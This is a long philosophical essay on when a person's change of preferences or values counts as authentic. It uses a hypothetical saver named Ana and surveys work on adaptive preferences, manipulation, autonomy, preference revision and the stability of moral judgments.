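David Enoch has argued that theories of this kind have no justification for improving on people's actual desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports Enoch's example of a watch. We replace a weak battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, Enoch thinks that if something is good for Ana because she desires it, it makes no sense to correct her desires before consulting them. Correcting them would make sense only if they were supposed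 to track something that was good whether or not she desired it.

Sobel replies with another comparison. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might have her rinse her mouth between samples, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The rinsing makes sure that she is responding to the ice cream itself, without assuming that some flavour is correct. On his view, informed desires have more authority because they are responses to what the options would really be like.

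This answer seems good as long as the person's tastes stay the same during the tasting. It justifies telling Ana about the rents and the commute, but not correcting her January desires by what she learned from having the child, because that experience also changed what she likes, and that change isn't easily undone.

### Endorsement that someone else planted

In history C, the group has spent months getting Ana to endorse her new outlook. Watson raises this problem against Frankfurt with the example of the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who might well have the desires they want to have, even though their rulers conditioned them from birth to want what suits society. Watson concedes that his own theory faces the same problem, since conditioning can supply a person's values as easily as her second-order desires. It can presumably also give her a practical identity, such as being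 a loyal member of the group.

Brandt's and Railton's tests handle this case better, because the group has to hide certain facts from Ana. She might give up her new views if she read the hidden letters from her friends or learned what happened to earlier members. But the tests work only if the manipulation depends on ignorance. If the pressure has lasted long enough to change what she cares about most, she may read all the letters and feel nothing. Railton's adviser, Ana-Plus, would not help either, because she starts out as the Ana that the group produced.

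Frankfurt accepted this. In his later work, he held that if a person identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she came to have it. His view has some merit, since nobody chose the influences that first gave her values, and a planted desire can become central to a person's life. But it implies that a clumsy manipulator damages Ana's autonomy while a sufficiently thorough one does not. Most people would think the thorough one wrongs her more, so other philosophers add conditions on a person's history.

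### Being glad afterwards

People often defend a change by predicting that they will approve of it later. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) opens with a harmless example. Harman was deciding whether to work on her paper or see a film, and realised that the next day she would be glad if she had worked and would regret it if she had gone out. This helped her see that she should stay in and work.

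The same reasoning goes wrong in other cases. A teenager considering having a baby now may correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should have one now, when by waiting she could give a later child a much better start. Harman also discusses parents who could cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, they may come to love the person their child becomes, with the life and friends he has as a deaf man, and be glad they left him as he was. But expecting to be glad is a bad argument against curing him.

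Harman thinks the teenager and the parents can be entirely reasonable in their later gladness, without fooling themselves. Once a particular person exists and you love them, it makes sense to prefer the world that contains them as they are. You had no such attachment when you made the choice, so a later preference can be reasonable without showing that it was the right one to act on earlier.

Harman's point divides history B into two questions. Ana's gladness that she had the child doesn't show that she was right to have it, because she now loves that child. She has no such love for an empty bank account, so her gladness about giving up the house is somewhat better evidence that giving it up made sense. It isn't conclusive, because she may have spent the money on six months at home with the baby, and then she could hardly look back on the decision without thinking of those months.

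Later approval has also had a role in public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which steer people towards certain choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They propose that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well for a satellite navigation system, because the driver already knows where she wants to go. It is less clear when a nudge affects what people want, because it doesn't specify whether they should judge before or after the nudge.

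Pettigrew takes up this problem in *Nudging for Changing Selves*, developing a concern that Paul and Sunstein raised. A nudge may lead someone into an experience that changes her values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because of the change. Suppose a government sends newly married couples cheerful letters about family life, and an undecided couple has a child. They will probably be grateful for the letters. If the letters had praised travel and lie-ins, the same couple might have stayed childless and been grateful for that. Both campaigns would then meet the standard, so it can't help the government choose between them.

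Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out the letters, along with most things that a group like the one in history C could do to Ana. But it would also rule out every change that a person didn't welcome in advance, including the change in Ullmann-Margalit's happy but boring father. Pettigrew's solution is to give weight to a person's values at different times instead of letting one set decide.

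### How reliable is reflection?

All these tests depend on people knowing roughly what they want and why. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the photograph the participant had rejected and asked for the reasons behind the choice. By the most generous count, participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

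Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. It shows that a fluent, sincere explanation can be made up, so Ana's ability to give reasons for her June priorities is weak evidence that she adopted them for those reasons. But people have little at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces, and many participants may have liked both almost equally. The finding may not extend to a choice that matters as much to Ana as the one between a child and a house.

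Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested something closer to real values in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They had 160 people rate moral statements on a questionnaire, then used a trick sheet of paper to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

These studies concern what people say a few minutes later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén, Hall and colleagues (2018) tested whether the attitude itself changes. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. One group only had to confirm the answers, and the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants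 corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Their ratings had shifted towards the false answers both times, considerably more among those who had argued for them. A second experiment with 232 people found the same.

This undermines tests of endorsement more than choice blindness alone does, because asking people to reflect partly created new opinions as well as failing to reveal the ones they had. Railton noted in 1986 that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses, and here the effect lasted for days. If someone misremembers what Ana said in January and asks her to explain the misremembered view, explaining it could change her mind.

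The results are also limited because a week is short compared with the years over which people hold their values. Participants were reasoning from a false record that the experimenters had given them, so the experiments don't show that reflection misleads people who have an accurate record of what they used to think. Frankfurt could also say that if a participant now wholeheartedly endorses the new opinion, it has become hers, though few people would find that comforting if the opinion decided their vote.

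When someone changes, friends may say that she has finally become herself, or that she isn't herself any more, and their own values can bias that judgment. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to read about characters' behaviour and say how far it reflected each character's true self (who they really are deep down). Participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour that they considered morally good. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which behaviour reflected it, in line with their own moral values. It made little difference whether the behaviour came from the character's beliefs or feelings.

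So if Ana's friends agree that the real Ana came out when she had the child, they may say so mainly because they approve of putting children first. A friend who admires independence might say the real Ana was the one who was saving. The experiments don't show that people have no true self, or that Ana's own view of herself is equally biased. But when Ana looks back on January, she judges someone whose values she no longer shares, much as her friends do.

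## How the change came about

Ana and her friends may all misjudge which values are really hers, so it may help to ask how she came to hold them. With a process test, we judge a change by how it came about, not by what the person now wants. People who disagree about whether a house matters more than time with a child might still agree that nobody should change Ana's mind by keeping her from her friends.

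### The fox and the grapes

In the old fable, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Jon Elster (2016) calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983. An adaptive preference is one shaped by what is available, as when someone stops wanting what they cannot have.

Utilitarians judge actions and policies by how much welfare they produce. The fox is an awkward case for those who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. He doesn't want the grapes, so by that measure he loses nothing when someone fences off the vine. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason to keep them from him.

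Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that you can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Sometimes it seems right to change the preference. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, and singing lessons won't help, her parents may do her a kindness by interesting her in painting or introducing her to punk. But suppose a machine could delete all your unsatisfied preferences and make you want, as strongly as possible, whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon were even, you would be delighted that it was. Everyone connected would be perfectly satisfied, yet most of us would refuse to be connected. A utilitarian can't explain the refusal by saying that people strongly prefer to keep their own preferences, because the machine could remove that preference first.

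Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This rule would give sensible answers here, but a theory that values only satisfied preferences can't justify it, because such a theory gives no reason to favour people's current preferences over the ones the machine would give them. Zinke suspects that something else justifies the rule, such as the value of being the author of one's own preferences.

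### Adapting on purpose

Suppose a runner injures her knee and knows she will never race again, so she sets out to learn to enjoy swimming. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't think it has the fault he finds in the fox. But the runner and the fox have both adjusted their wants to fit their options, so he needs to explain how the two cases differ.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work of how the fox's change differs from character planning, and rejects them all. The first is that the fox's change is purely causal, whereas character planning is deliberate. But deliberate decisions have causes too. The second is that the fox's change happens behind his back. But so do many harmless changes, since people rarely set out to make themselves hungry or sleepy. The third is that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas a planner's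 are shaped by what she wants to want. Against this, Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want to be obedient. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she wants to have only obedient desires, and she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. It is hard to see this change as autonomous, even though what she wants to want has shaped her preferences.

Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference comes from a covert influence, one that can explain the preference only while he is unaware of it. The fox can't go on finding the grapes sour once he admits to himself that he does so because they are out of reach. The runner, however, can say that she is learning to love swimming because of her knee and still keep swimming. The cause of hunger isn't covert in this sense either, since you stay hungry even when you know why you are. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person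 Perspective* (2015), Colburn goes further and holds that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown what is wrong with such preferences. Someone might learn what gave her a taste for ice cream and go on liking it. The hidden cause wasn't her reason for eating ice cream, and it need not be what sustains the taste. One could add that a hidden cause matters only if she would reject the preference after discovering the cause. Bruckner thinks Colburn has some sympathy with this.

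Bruckner had already defended many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismissed as irrational. He thinks such a preference can be fully rational and worth pursuing if the person approves of it on reflection, and that she should consider both what the preference is for and how she formed it. This seems right about the runner. But Bruckner's test has the same weaknesses as other tests of endorsement, since the wife in Friedman's example would probably approve of her own obedience.

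Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the preferences each process produces. He argues that a planner's preferences end up fitting together, while the fox's don't. The fox changes his mind about these particular grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes good. If he still likes ripe red grapes, and can see that these are ripe and red, then his contempt for them doesn't match his other tastes. An observer can look for this mismatch. If a bank refused Ana a mortgage and she then announced that houses are a burden, a friend might ask whether she thinks her sister's house is a burden too.

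David Zimmerman objects that Bovens focuses too much on the content of preferences and so misses some kinds of adaptation. For instance, a fox who came to dislike all grapes would be consistent, even though his preferences would have changed in the same way.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) attributes the fault to a mistake in reasoning. Suppose you care more about a car's fuel economy than its elegant interior because you have a long commute, but you can't get the economical car. That gives you a good reason to buy the elegant one, but no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less, because your commute is just as long. Similarly, the fox has a reason to give up on the grapes but no reason to think worse of them.

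By that standard, the runner may be at fault too. Her knee gives her a reason to stop racing, and the prospect of years of frustration gives her a reason to want to care less about races, but neither makes racing less worthwhile. In her defence, she needn't pretend otherwise. Elster quotes a remark by S.-C. Kolm that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. The runner has no such illusion. She brought about her change of heart herself, though it corrects no mistake about the value of running.

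### Adapting to an unjust life

Dale Dorsey thinks that when an adaptive preference is bad, something other than the adaptation makes it bad. Two examples from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, discussed in Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), give this view some support. Nussbaum talked to women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services, and who didn't think this was bad because they had never known anything else. She also describes a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird. The women and the child have all fitted their wants to what they could have, but only the women's contentment is troubling. Nussbaum thinks that explaining why requires a theory of justice and of the central goods in a human life, which tells us what people have a right to expect.

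Serene Khader reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks an adaptive preference is a problem when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and also arises from bad conditions. If we looked only at how preferences form, we might have to suspect almost everything that very poor people want, since poverty affects so much of it. It is also easy to misread how a preference formed. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* reports Khader's finding that women who see no point in their own schooling often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth, so it can be a mistake to assume that they have come to feel inferior.

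Terlazzo thinks judging preferences by a theory of the good life can be disrespectful, even if nobody forces anyone to live by it. A government that opens a school without making attendance compulsory respects people's right to act on their own convictions. But suppose a woman declines to attend for religious reasons, and the government officially treats her preference as a symptom of deprivation. It still lets her do as she likes, but it refuses to recognise that what she values might be valuable. Terlazzo makes this objection to Nussbaum and believes it applies to Khader too.

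David Enoch tries to avoid relying on a theory of the good life by proposing that a preference is not autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it in the appropriate way. This handles the case of the child who can't fly, since nobody has wronged him. A harder case is a man imprisoned on a false charge who comes to love poetry because the prison library has little else. Unless Enoch can explain why injustice didn't shape that love in the appropriate way, his proposal implies that the love isn't autonomous.

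Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from one point in her life and unobjectionable when judged from another, because a transformative experience may have changed her.

### When other people take over

In history C, the worry is that other people have taken control of what Ana wants. The fox is a poor model for her there, because the group has left her fully able to buy a house.

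Gerald Dworkin thinks an autonomous person must identify with her desires and values after critical reflection. He also requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual" (Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). He calls this requirement procedural independence, and he thinks influences such as hypnosis and manipulation violate it.

Influence can come from other people without being alien. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy hold that social ties need not conflict with deciding one's own course. A good teacher changes what her pupils care about and leaves them better able to judge the next thing they read. Dworkin wants to separate influences that improve people's ability to reflect from those that subvert it. The aim is sensible, but the definition alone doesn't settle which kind of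 influence the group has had on Ana. Vice argues that someone could meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

John Christman lets the person judge her own history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he says that a desire is autonomous if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she acquired it. To be alienated, she would have to feel that she couldn't accept the desire as part of who she is, not just wish that things had gone differently.

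Suppose that in history C someone shows Ana messages in which members of the group planned how to keep her friends away. She might be appalled, and no longer able to hold her new views without thinking of those messages. In history B, she could look back over the birth and the weeks after it and probably find nothing she wanted to disown.

An advantage of Christman's test is that we can use it without first defining manipulation. But it can reject a change that was harmless or accept one produced by manipulation. A man might be so mortified to learn that he took up opera to impress a snobbish uncle that he can hardly bear to listen to it, though there was never anything wrong with his love of opera. And after enough months with the group, Ana might read the messages and feel grateful that its members took so much trouble over her. Christman tries to exclude cases like hers by requiring that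 nothing has impaired the person's reflection. Ana's own reaction then no longer settles the question, because we also have to find out what the group did and whether such methods damage a person's judgement.

### Mele's manipulated twin

Alfred Mele devised a case to show that a person's history can matter even if her present attitudes give no sign of it. A philosophy professor works extremely hard, and she has made herself that way through years of her own choices. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers. Without Beth's knowledge, they study the professor, give Beth the same values, and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as her colleague and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her devotion.

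Because the two women have the same relevant attitudes, a test based only on present attitudes must count both women's devotion as their own or neither's. But most people would say that the professor's devotion is her own and that Beth's isn't, at least on the first morning. If they are right, no test of this kind can be correct. Requiring a further attitude, such as a third-order desire or a practical identity, doesn't help, because the brainwashers can install that too.

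In *Instant Agents, Minutelings, and Radical Reversals* (2019), Mele uses similar cases to argue about moral responsibility. Manipulators give a morally wonderful person despicable values overnight, and do the reverse to a despicable person. Most of us would be much happier about the second change. But the process is the same in both cases, so a test based only on process must give the same result for both.

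Matheson, in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, defends a test that looks only at a person's present psychology. A mental state belongs to her if it is part of a coherent set of her psychological states, or if such a set partly grounds it. Matheson explains coherence in terms of narrative. Beth might fail this test, because she still remembers the friends and hobbies she used to put before philosophy, but nothing she remembers explains why she stopped caring about them. But the brainwashers could give her a false memory of a gradual change of heart, and it would be odd if this further deception made the values hers. If Matheson replied that the story has to be true, his test would depend on her history.

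One might instead distrust the common reaction to Beth. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute about why manipulated people seem unfree. Many compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, say we are responding to the damage manipulation does to a person's capacities. Mele's brainwashers leave Beth able to think as well as ever, so if the compatibilists are right, our reaction to her may be a habit learned from real victims, whose capacities were damaged. Incompatibilists say we are responding to a lack of ultimate control. But nobody has ultimate control over their genes or upbringing, so this explanation casts doubt on the professor's freedom too.

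Mele's own explanation separates the two women better. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her mental life, including her ability to assess and revise her values. The professor did not choose the values she started with, but for years she was able to assess and revise them.

Mele also imagines instant agents, who come into existence as adults with complete personalities. Because they have no past, they raise the question of whether a person needs a good history or only has to lack a bad one, which Mele was still discussing in 2025. When judging someone like Ana, it seems better to look for a bad history than to require a good one, since few people worked their way to their values.

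### Three people who come to love jazz

In *Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann, a writer on AI, gives a more demanding account of changes of value in general. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. A person may replace one value with another, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally; add a value, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too; or refine a value, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently. For example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or to favour a strong state that keeps the peace.

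Ammann then asks which changes are legitimate. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, so hers is also a test of process. She suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person undergoing it directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

She describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a jazz concert, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts. He resembles Callard's aspirants, and he could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermine her ability to direct the process. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts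 offering videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, the system probably serves the company's income more than Finley's interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But none of this comes close to what the cult did to Elsa. All three end up loving jazz, so we can't explain our different reactions by saying something is wrong with loving jazz.

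One of Ammann's readers objected that she had made changes of value sound worse than they are. The reader said that real cults are bad at keeping their recruits, whereas ordinary social groups change people all the time. On the reader's account, newcomers to a group only pretend to share its values at first, but others see through the pretence, so the newcomers come to hold the values sincerely. The reader thought this was fine. If the reader is right, requiring people to direct their own changes would cast doubt on much of normal life.

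The same reader considered three other tests and saw a problem with each. First, a change might be illegitimate if something physically interferes with the brain, as when an iron rod goes through someone's skull or heroin takes over his desires. But antidepressants also act on the brain. Second, a change might be acceptable if the person chooses it, but a patient could choose antidepressants without knowing that they will cause schizophrenia in his case. Third, the person might also have to know what the change will be. Here the reader imagined a pill that makes Gandhi 1% more like a murderer and earns him a million dollars. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but taking one makes him more willing to take the next, and he could end up as someone he would have hated to become.

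Another reader suggested that it can be right to start a change that one can't safely stop, just as it can be right to cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. The change might be acceptable if the person approves of it now and would still approve if she knew more. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that each person has a single better-informed version, or that we could know what it would approve of. She admitted that her standard gives up some good outcomes. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process let each person back out. But she thinks that abandoning the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

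Ammann also says that self-determination doesn't fully explain legitimacy, and she wants to test her account on parenting and education.

### Changes nobody fully controls

Parenting is a hard case for these tests, because small children can't direct the formation of their own values. If parents teach a child to be honest, she has no earlier considered values for them to bypass, and she can't refuse the lesson. Christman can ask her once she has grown up whether she feels alienated from what they taught her. Ammann's requirement that people be able to correct course may also work here if we apply it to childhood as a whole. Parents who punish every question leave their daughter less able to reconsider her values than parents who argue with her, even if both teach her the same things. But nobody can examine their values from outside their own society. One reader suggested that employers have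 instilled much of the value people place on a successful career. Ammann agreed that there are many such examples, and said that people can never fully escape the ideas around them, only find ways to push against them now and then.

Grief is a harder case for Ammann. The sociable man lost his taste for company when someone he loved died. He didn't choose that change and couldn't have stopped it, but it would be strange to call it illegitimate. He probably wouldn't feel alienated from it, because he understands why her death affected him so deeply. Procedural independence also seems to give the right result, since no one has interfered with his thinking.

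When people do try to control grief, the results can be worse. In *Alchemies of the Mind*, Elster (1999) describes someone who has lost a lover and eases the pain by deciding that the lover was never very attractive. This is sour grapes again, and it ruins his good memories, because he feels like a fool for spending so long with such a person. He can only get those memories back by thinking well of his lover again, which brings back the grief.

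Falling in love is also largely involuntary. A woman usually can't choose whether she will miss a man, even if she can choose whether to see him again. If she later learns that she first noticed him because he had her grandfather's laugh, she may be amused and love him no less. Her love would fail Colburn's test only if it depended on her not knowing this. Few people would want a much stricter test, because someone who deliberately steered every stage of falling in love would seem rather calculating.

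Antidepressants raise a different problem, because they can change what someone cares about without going through her judgement. Bypassing a person's judgement can't always be wrong, or it would be wrong to take them. A patient can use her judgement when she decides, with a doctor's advice, whether to start, and again when she decides whether to continue. That is enough to distinguish her from someone who is given the same pills without her knowledge. Her decision to continue is less reassuring if the drug also makes her indifferent to whether she keeps taking it.

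More control would not necessarily help her. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) uses Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" to discuss the manipulation objection to Frankfurt. Brain damage leaves the story's narrator unable to feel pleasure. An implant restores that ability, and he later gains the power to adjust what he enjoys. He then has more control over his tastes than other people have, but he has to set them with little basis for preferring one setting to another.

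These examples suggest that people don't have to direct a change as it happens. It seems more important that nobody has disabled their judgement, and that they can still learn what happened and think about it afterwards. A grieving man and a woman in love can usually do this. Elsa may not be able to, and Beth can't until someone tells her about the brainwashers.

### Ana's child and Ana's group

Before using any of these tests, someone would need to know whether Ana's values have changed. Ammann doesn't count what people do at gunpoint as a change of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns the desires that move a person to act. If the group had threatened Ana until she sent her June message, she might still want the house as much as before. In that case, she would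 need help to escape, and there would be no new preference to assess.

If her values have changed, each test needs different facts about how it happened.

| Test | What one needs to know | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colburn: covert influence | Whether the change depends on her not knowing its cause | Probably not | It may, if fear of losing the group is behind it |
| Bovens: coherence | Whether her view of this house fits her view of others | Probably | Depends how thorough the group has been |
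| Khader: flourishing | Whether conditions were bad, and whether the new preference harms her basic wellbeing | No sign of either | Bad conditions, and harm if she ends up with no money or friends |
| Dworkin: procedural independence | Who influenced her reflection, and by what means | Mostly her family, by ordinary means | The group, by pressure and isolation |
| Christman: alienation | How she would react to the full story with her judgement intact | Probably calmly | She might well disown the change |
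| Mele: bypassing | Whether anything bypassed her judgement | Perhaps, in part | Perhaps, in part |
| Ammann: legitimacy | Whether she directed the change and could correct its course | In part | Hardly at all |

History B does well on most of these tests, but not perfectly. Bodily changes and lack of sleep may have altered what Ana cares about without going through her judgement. She also couldn't have stopped the change by deciding not to love the baby. But requiring full control would mean rejecting her new priorities, along with those of most parents. It would be more useful to ask whether she can think about the house now, and whether she has had a night's sleep and a conversation with someone who doesn't mind what she decides. It would also help to know whether she lost interest in the house before or after she worked out the cost of childcare. If it was after, she may have decided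 that she couldn't afford both, or, like the fox with the grapes, she may have stopped wanting the house because she couldn't have it.

In history C, daily pressure alone might not be enough to condemn Ana's change, since parents, friends and colleagues also repeat themselves. Cutting her off from her friends is much worse. Courts consider similar facts in cases of undue influence. An investigator would want to know who stopped the visits, whether Ana could leave for a weekend, what happened to members who disagreed, and whether she ever asked for time to think. Her friends could say when she stopped answering their calls, but they may not know why. The group's members know, but they have the most to gain from saying that it was her own idea.

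## Persistence over time

According to the test of persistence, a real change of mind lasts through the following days or months, while a fluctuation passes. If Ana is angry tonight and wants the house again at breakfast, few people would say that she had changed her mind. Applying this test only requires waiting, whereas finding out how a change came about usually requires witnesses, and in history C the best-informed witnesses belong to the group.

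A preference that has lasted is less likely to depend on a particular mood or event. If Ana still wants in September what she wanted in June, her wish has lasted through good nights and bad ones, and probably through an argument or two with her sister. Persistence matters more when the consequences of acting on a wish will last. Ana would need months to rebuild the fund, so a wish that will be gone by morning is a poor guide to spending it, though it may be a good guide to choosing dinner.

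### Changing as little as possible

Some philosophers think people should keep their preferences unless there is a reason to change them. Sven Ove Hansson's model of preference revision starts with someone who has adopted a new preference and has to make the others consistent with it. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) illustrates the model with three restaurants. You prefer Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and so Afghan to Chinese. Then you try two of the menus again and come to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If you changed nothing else, your preferences would be circular.

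| New ranking, best first | Old comparisons you reverse |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Chinese, Afghan over Bangladeshi |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Chinese, Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | All three |

Hansson's rule is to choose the ranking most similar to the old one. If we measure similarity by counting reversed comparisons, the rule excludes the last ranking and leaves a tie between the other two. Grüne-Yanoff allows exceptions. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, perhaps because both have a Pakistani chef, coming to prefer Chinese food to one may be a reason to prefer it to the other too.

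The principle behind this is that a person is justified in keeping a preference that fits with her others until she has reasons against it at least as good as her reasons for it. So in history A, Ana should go on wanting a house even while she takes her money out of the company.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for being conservative about changing preferences. First, changing them takes effort, because a person has to work out what else must change and then live by the result, which is hard when appetite or addiction is involved. Second, preferences preserve past reasoning. Ana may have spent a winter comparing rents and mortgages, then forgotten the figures and kept the conclusion. Third, preferences are part of who a person is, and nobody could carry out long-range plans if their preferences kept changing without need.

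Only the point about past reasoning suggests that the old preference might be better, and it applies only if there was some reasoning to preserve. The difficulty of changing a preference can't show this, since an addict's craving is among the hardest to give up. The need for stable plans supports whichever preference a person has built her life around. At first this favours the house, but if Ana rents a flat near her sister and finds a job there, within a year it will favour staying there.

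Hansson's model also takes the new preference for granted. It limits how much else should change, but it would work the same way for Ana's angry wish as for a considered one. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* develops a minimal-change theory in which a person's more trusted preferences serve as anchors when others change. Someone would still have to decide which preferences to trust, and might reasonably start with how long Ana has held each one.

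### When to reopen a settled plan

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes how to revise a plan from when to reconsider it. The philosopher Michael Bratman discusses when to reconsider in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. He thinks people make plans because they can't think everything through at the moment of acting, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Someone who reconsidered every plan each morning would lose both benefits, so people normally leave a settled plan alone.

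You can't rationally intend to do something you believe is impossible, so you have to reconsider a decision if you learn that you can't carry it out. You have no cause to reconsider if, for example, you only learn of a further reason for what you decided. The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre, and on arriving you find that the tickets cost more than you expected. You might choose differently if you reconsidered, but Bratman points out that reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans, so it is worthwhile only if the improvement would outweigh the time and disruption.

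Suppose Ana reads in March that another bank pays slightly more interest, worth about £5 over the first year. She would switch if she looked into it, but looking into it would take an evening. She can reasonably carry on as she is, even though she would choose the other bank if she were starting from scratch. But news that her savings company may fail would easily justify spending an evening looking into it.

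People can't make this calculation every time, because it would use up the time they were trying to save. They rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges these by their long-run effects. A habit of leaving plans alone can be reasonable even if it sometimes makes a person miss something better. Cariani proposes that artificial agents reconsider a plan when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in a respect they can check with almost no effort. A trigger this quick to check will sometimes be wrong, but a perfect one would make further deliberation unnecessary.

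Bratman's argument explains why Ana didn't need to rethink the fund every payday between January and June. It supports the January plan much less once she has reconsidered it, because he defends the habit of sticking to a plan mainly for cases in which people don't stop to deliberate. In history B, she may have lain awake for weeks deliberating. In history D, she may not have reconsidered anything. She is furious, the money is there, and she is no longer thinking about the plan.

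### How much people's answers vary

Knowing how often people give different answers when nothing much has happened helps in judging whether a new answer is a change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, drinking and number of children. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

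On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers define response stability as the share of times someone gives their usual answer. A person who sees a case ten times and picks the same patient eight times scores 0.8.

Response stability ignores the order of the answers, which matters most for persistence. Someone who picks patient A five times and then patient B five times seems to have changed their mind, while someone who alternates between them seems unable to decide, yet both score 0.5.

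Model stability comes closer to capturing this difference. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's answers, to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each feature of the patients. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices between thousands of random pairs of patients, and counted how often the predictions matched, with a correction for chance:

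model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 90% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.8. Scores tended to be slightly lower when sessions were further apart.

Keswani and colleagues split the participants into four groups, at the median for the stability of their answers and the median for the stability of their models. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models went on weighing many features in much the same way, so they were probably wavering over close calls. The 153 who were unstable on both measures changed their weights a good deal and answered faster than those 55, which could mean they were rethinking the problem or being careless. The other two groups, 147 people stable on both measures and 49 with stable answers but unstable models, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went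 on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired.

Careless answers can make the fitted weights vary, so an unstable model doesn't prove that someone's values have changed. The researchers got better evidence by trying to predict later answers from earlier ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the predictions usually got worse as more questions went by. Noise alone would have made the predictions equally bad throughout, unless people also became more careless, so some of these participants had probably changed how they judged the cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed, and that researchers also need to ask for reasons.

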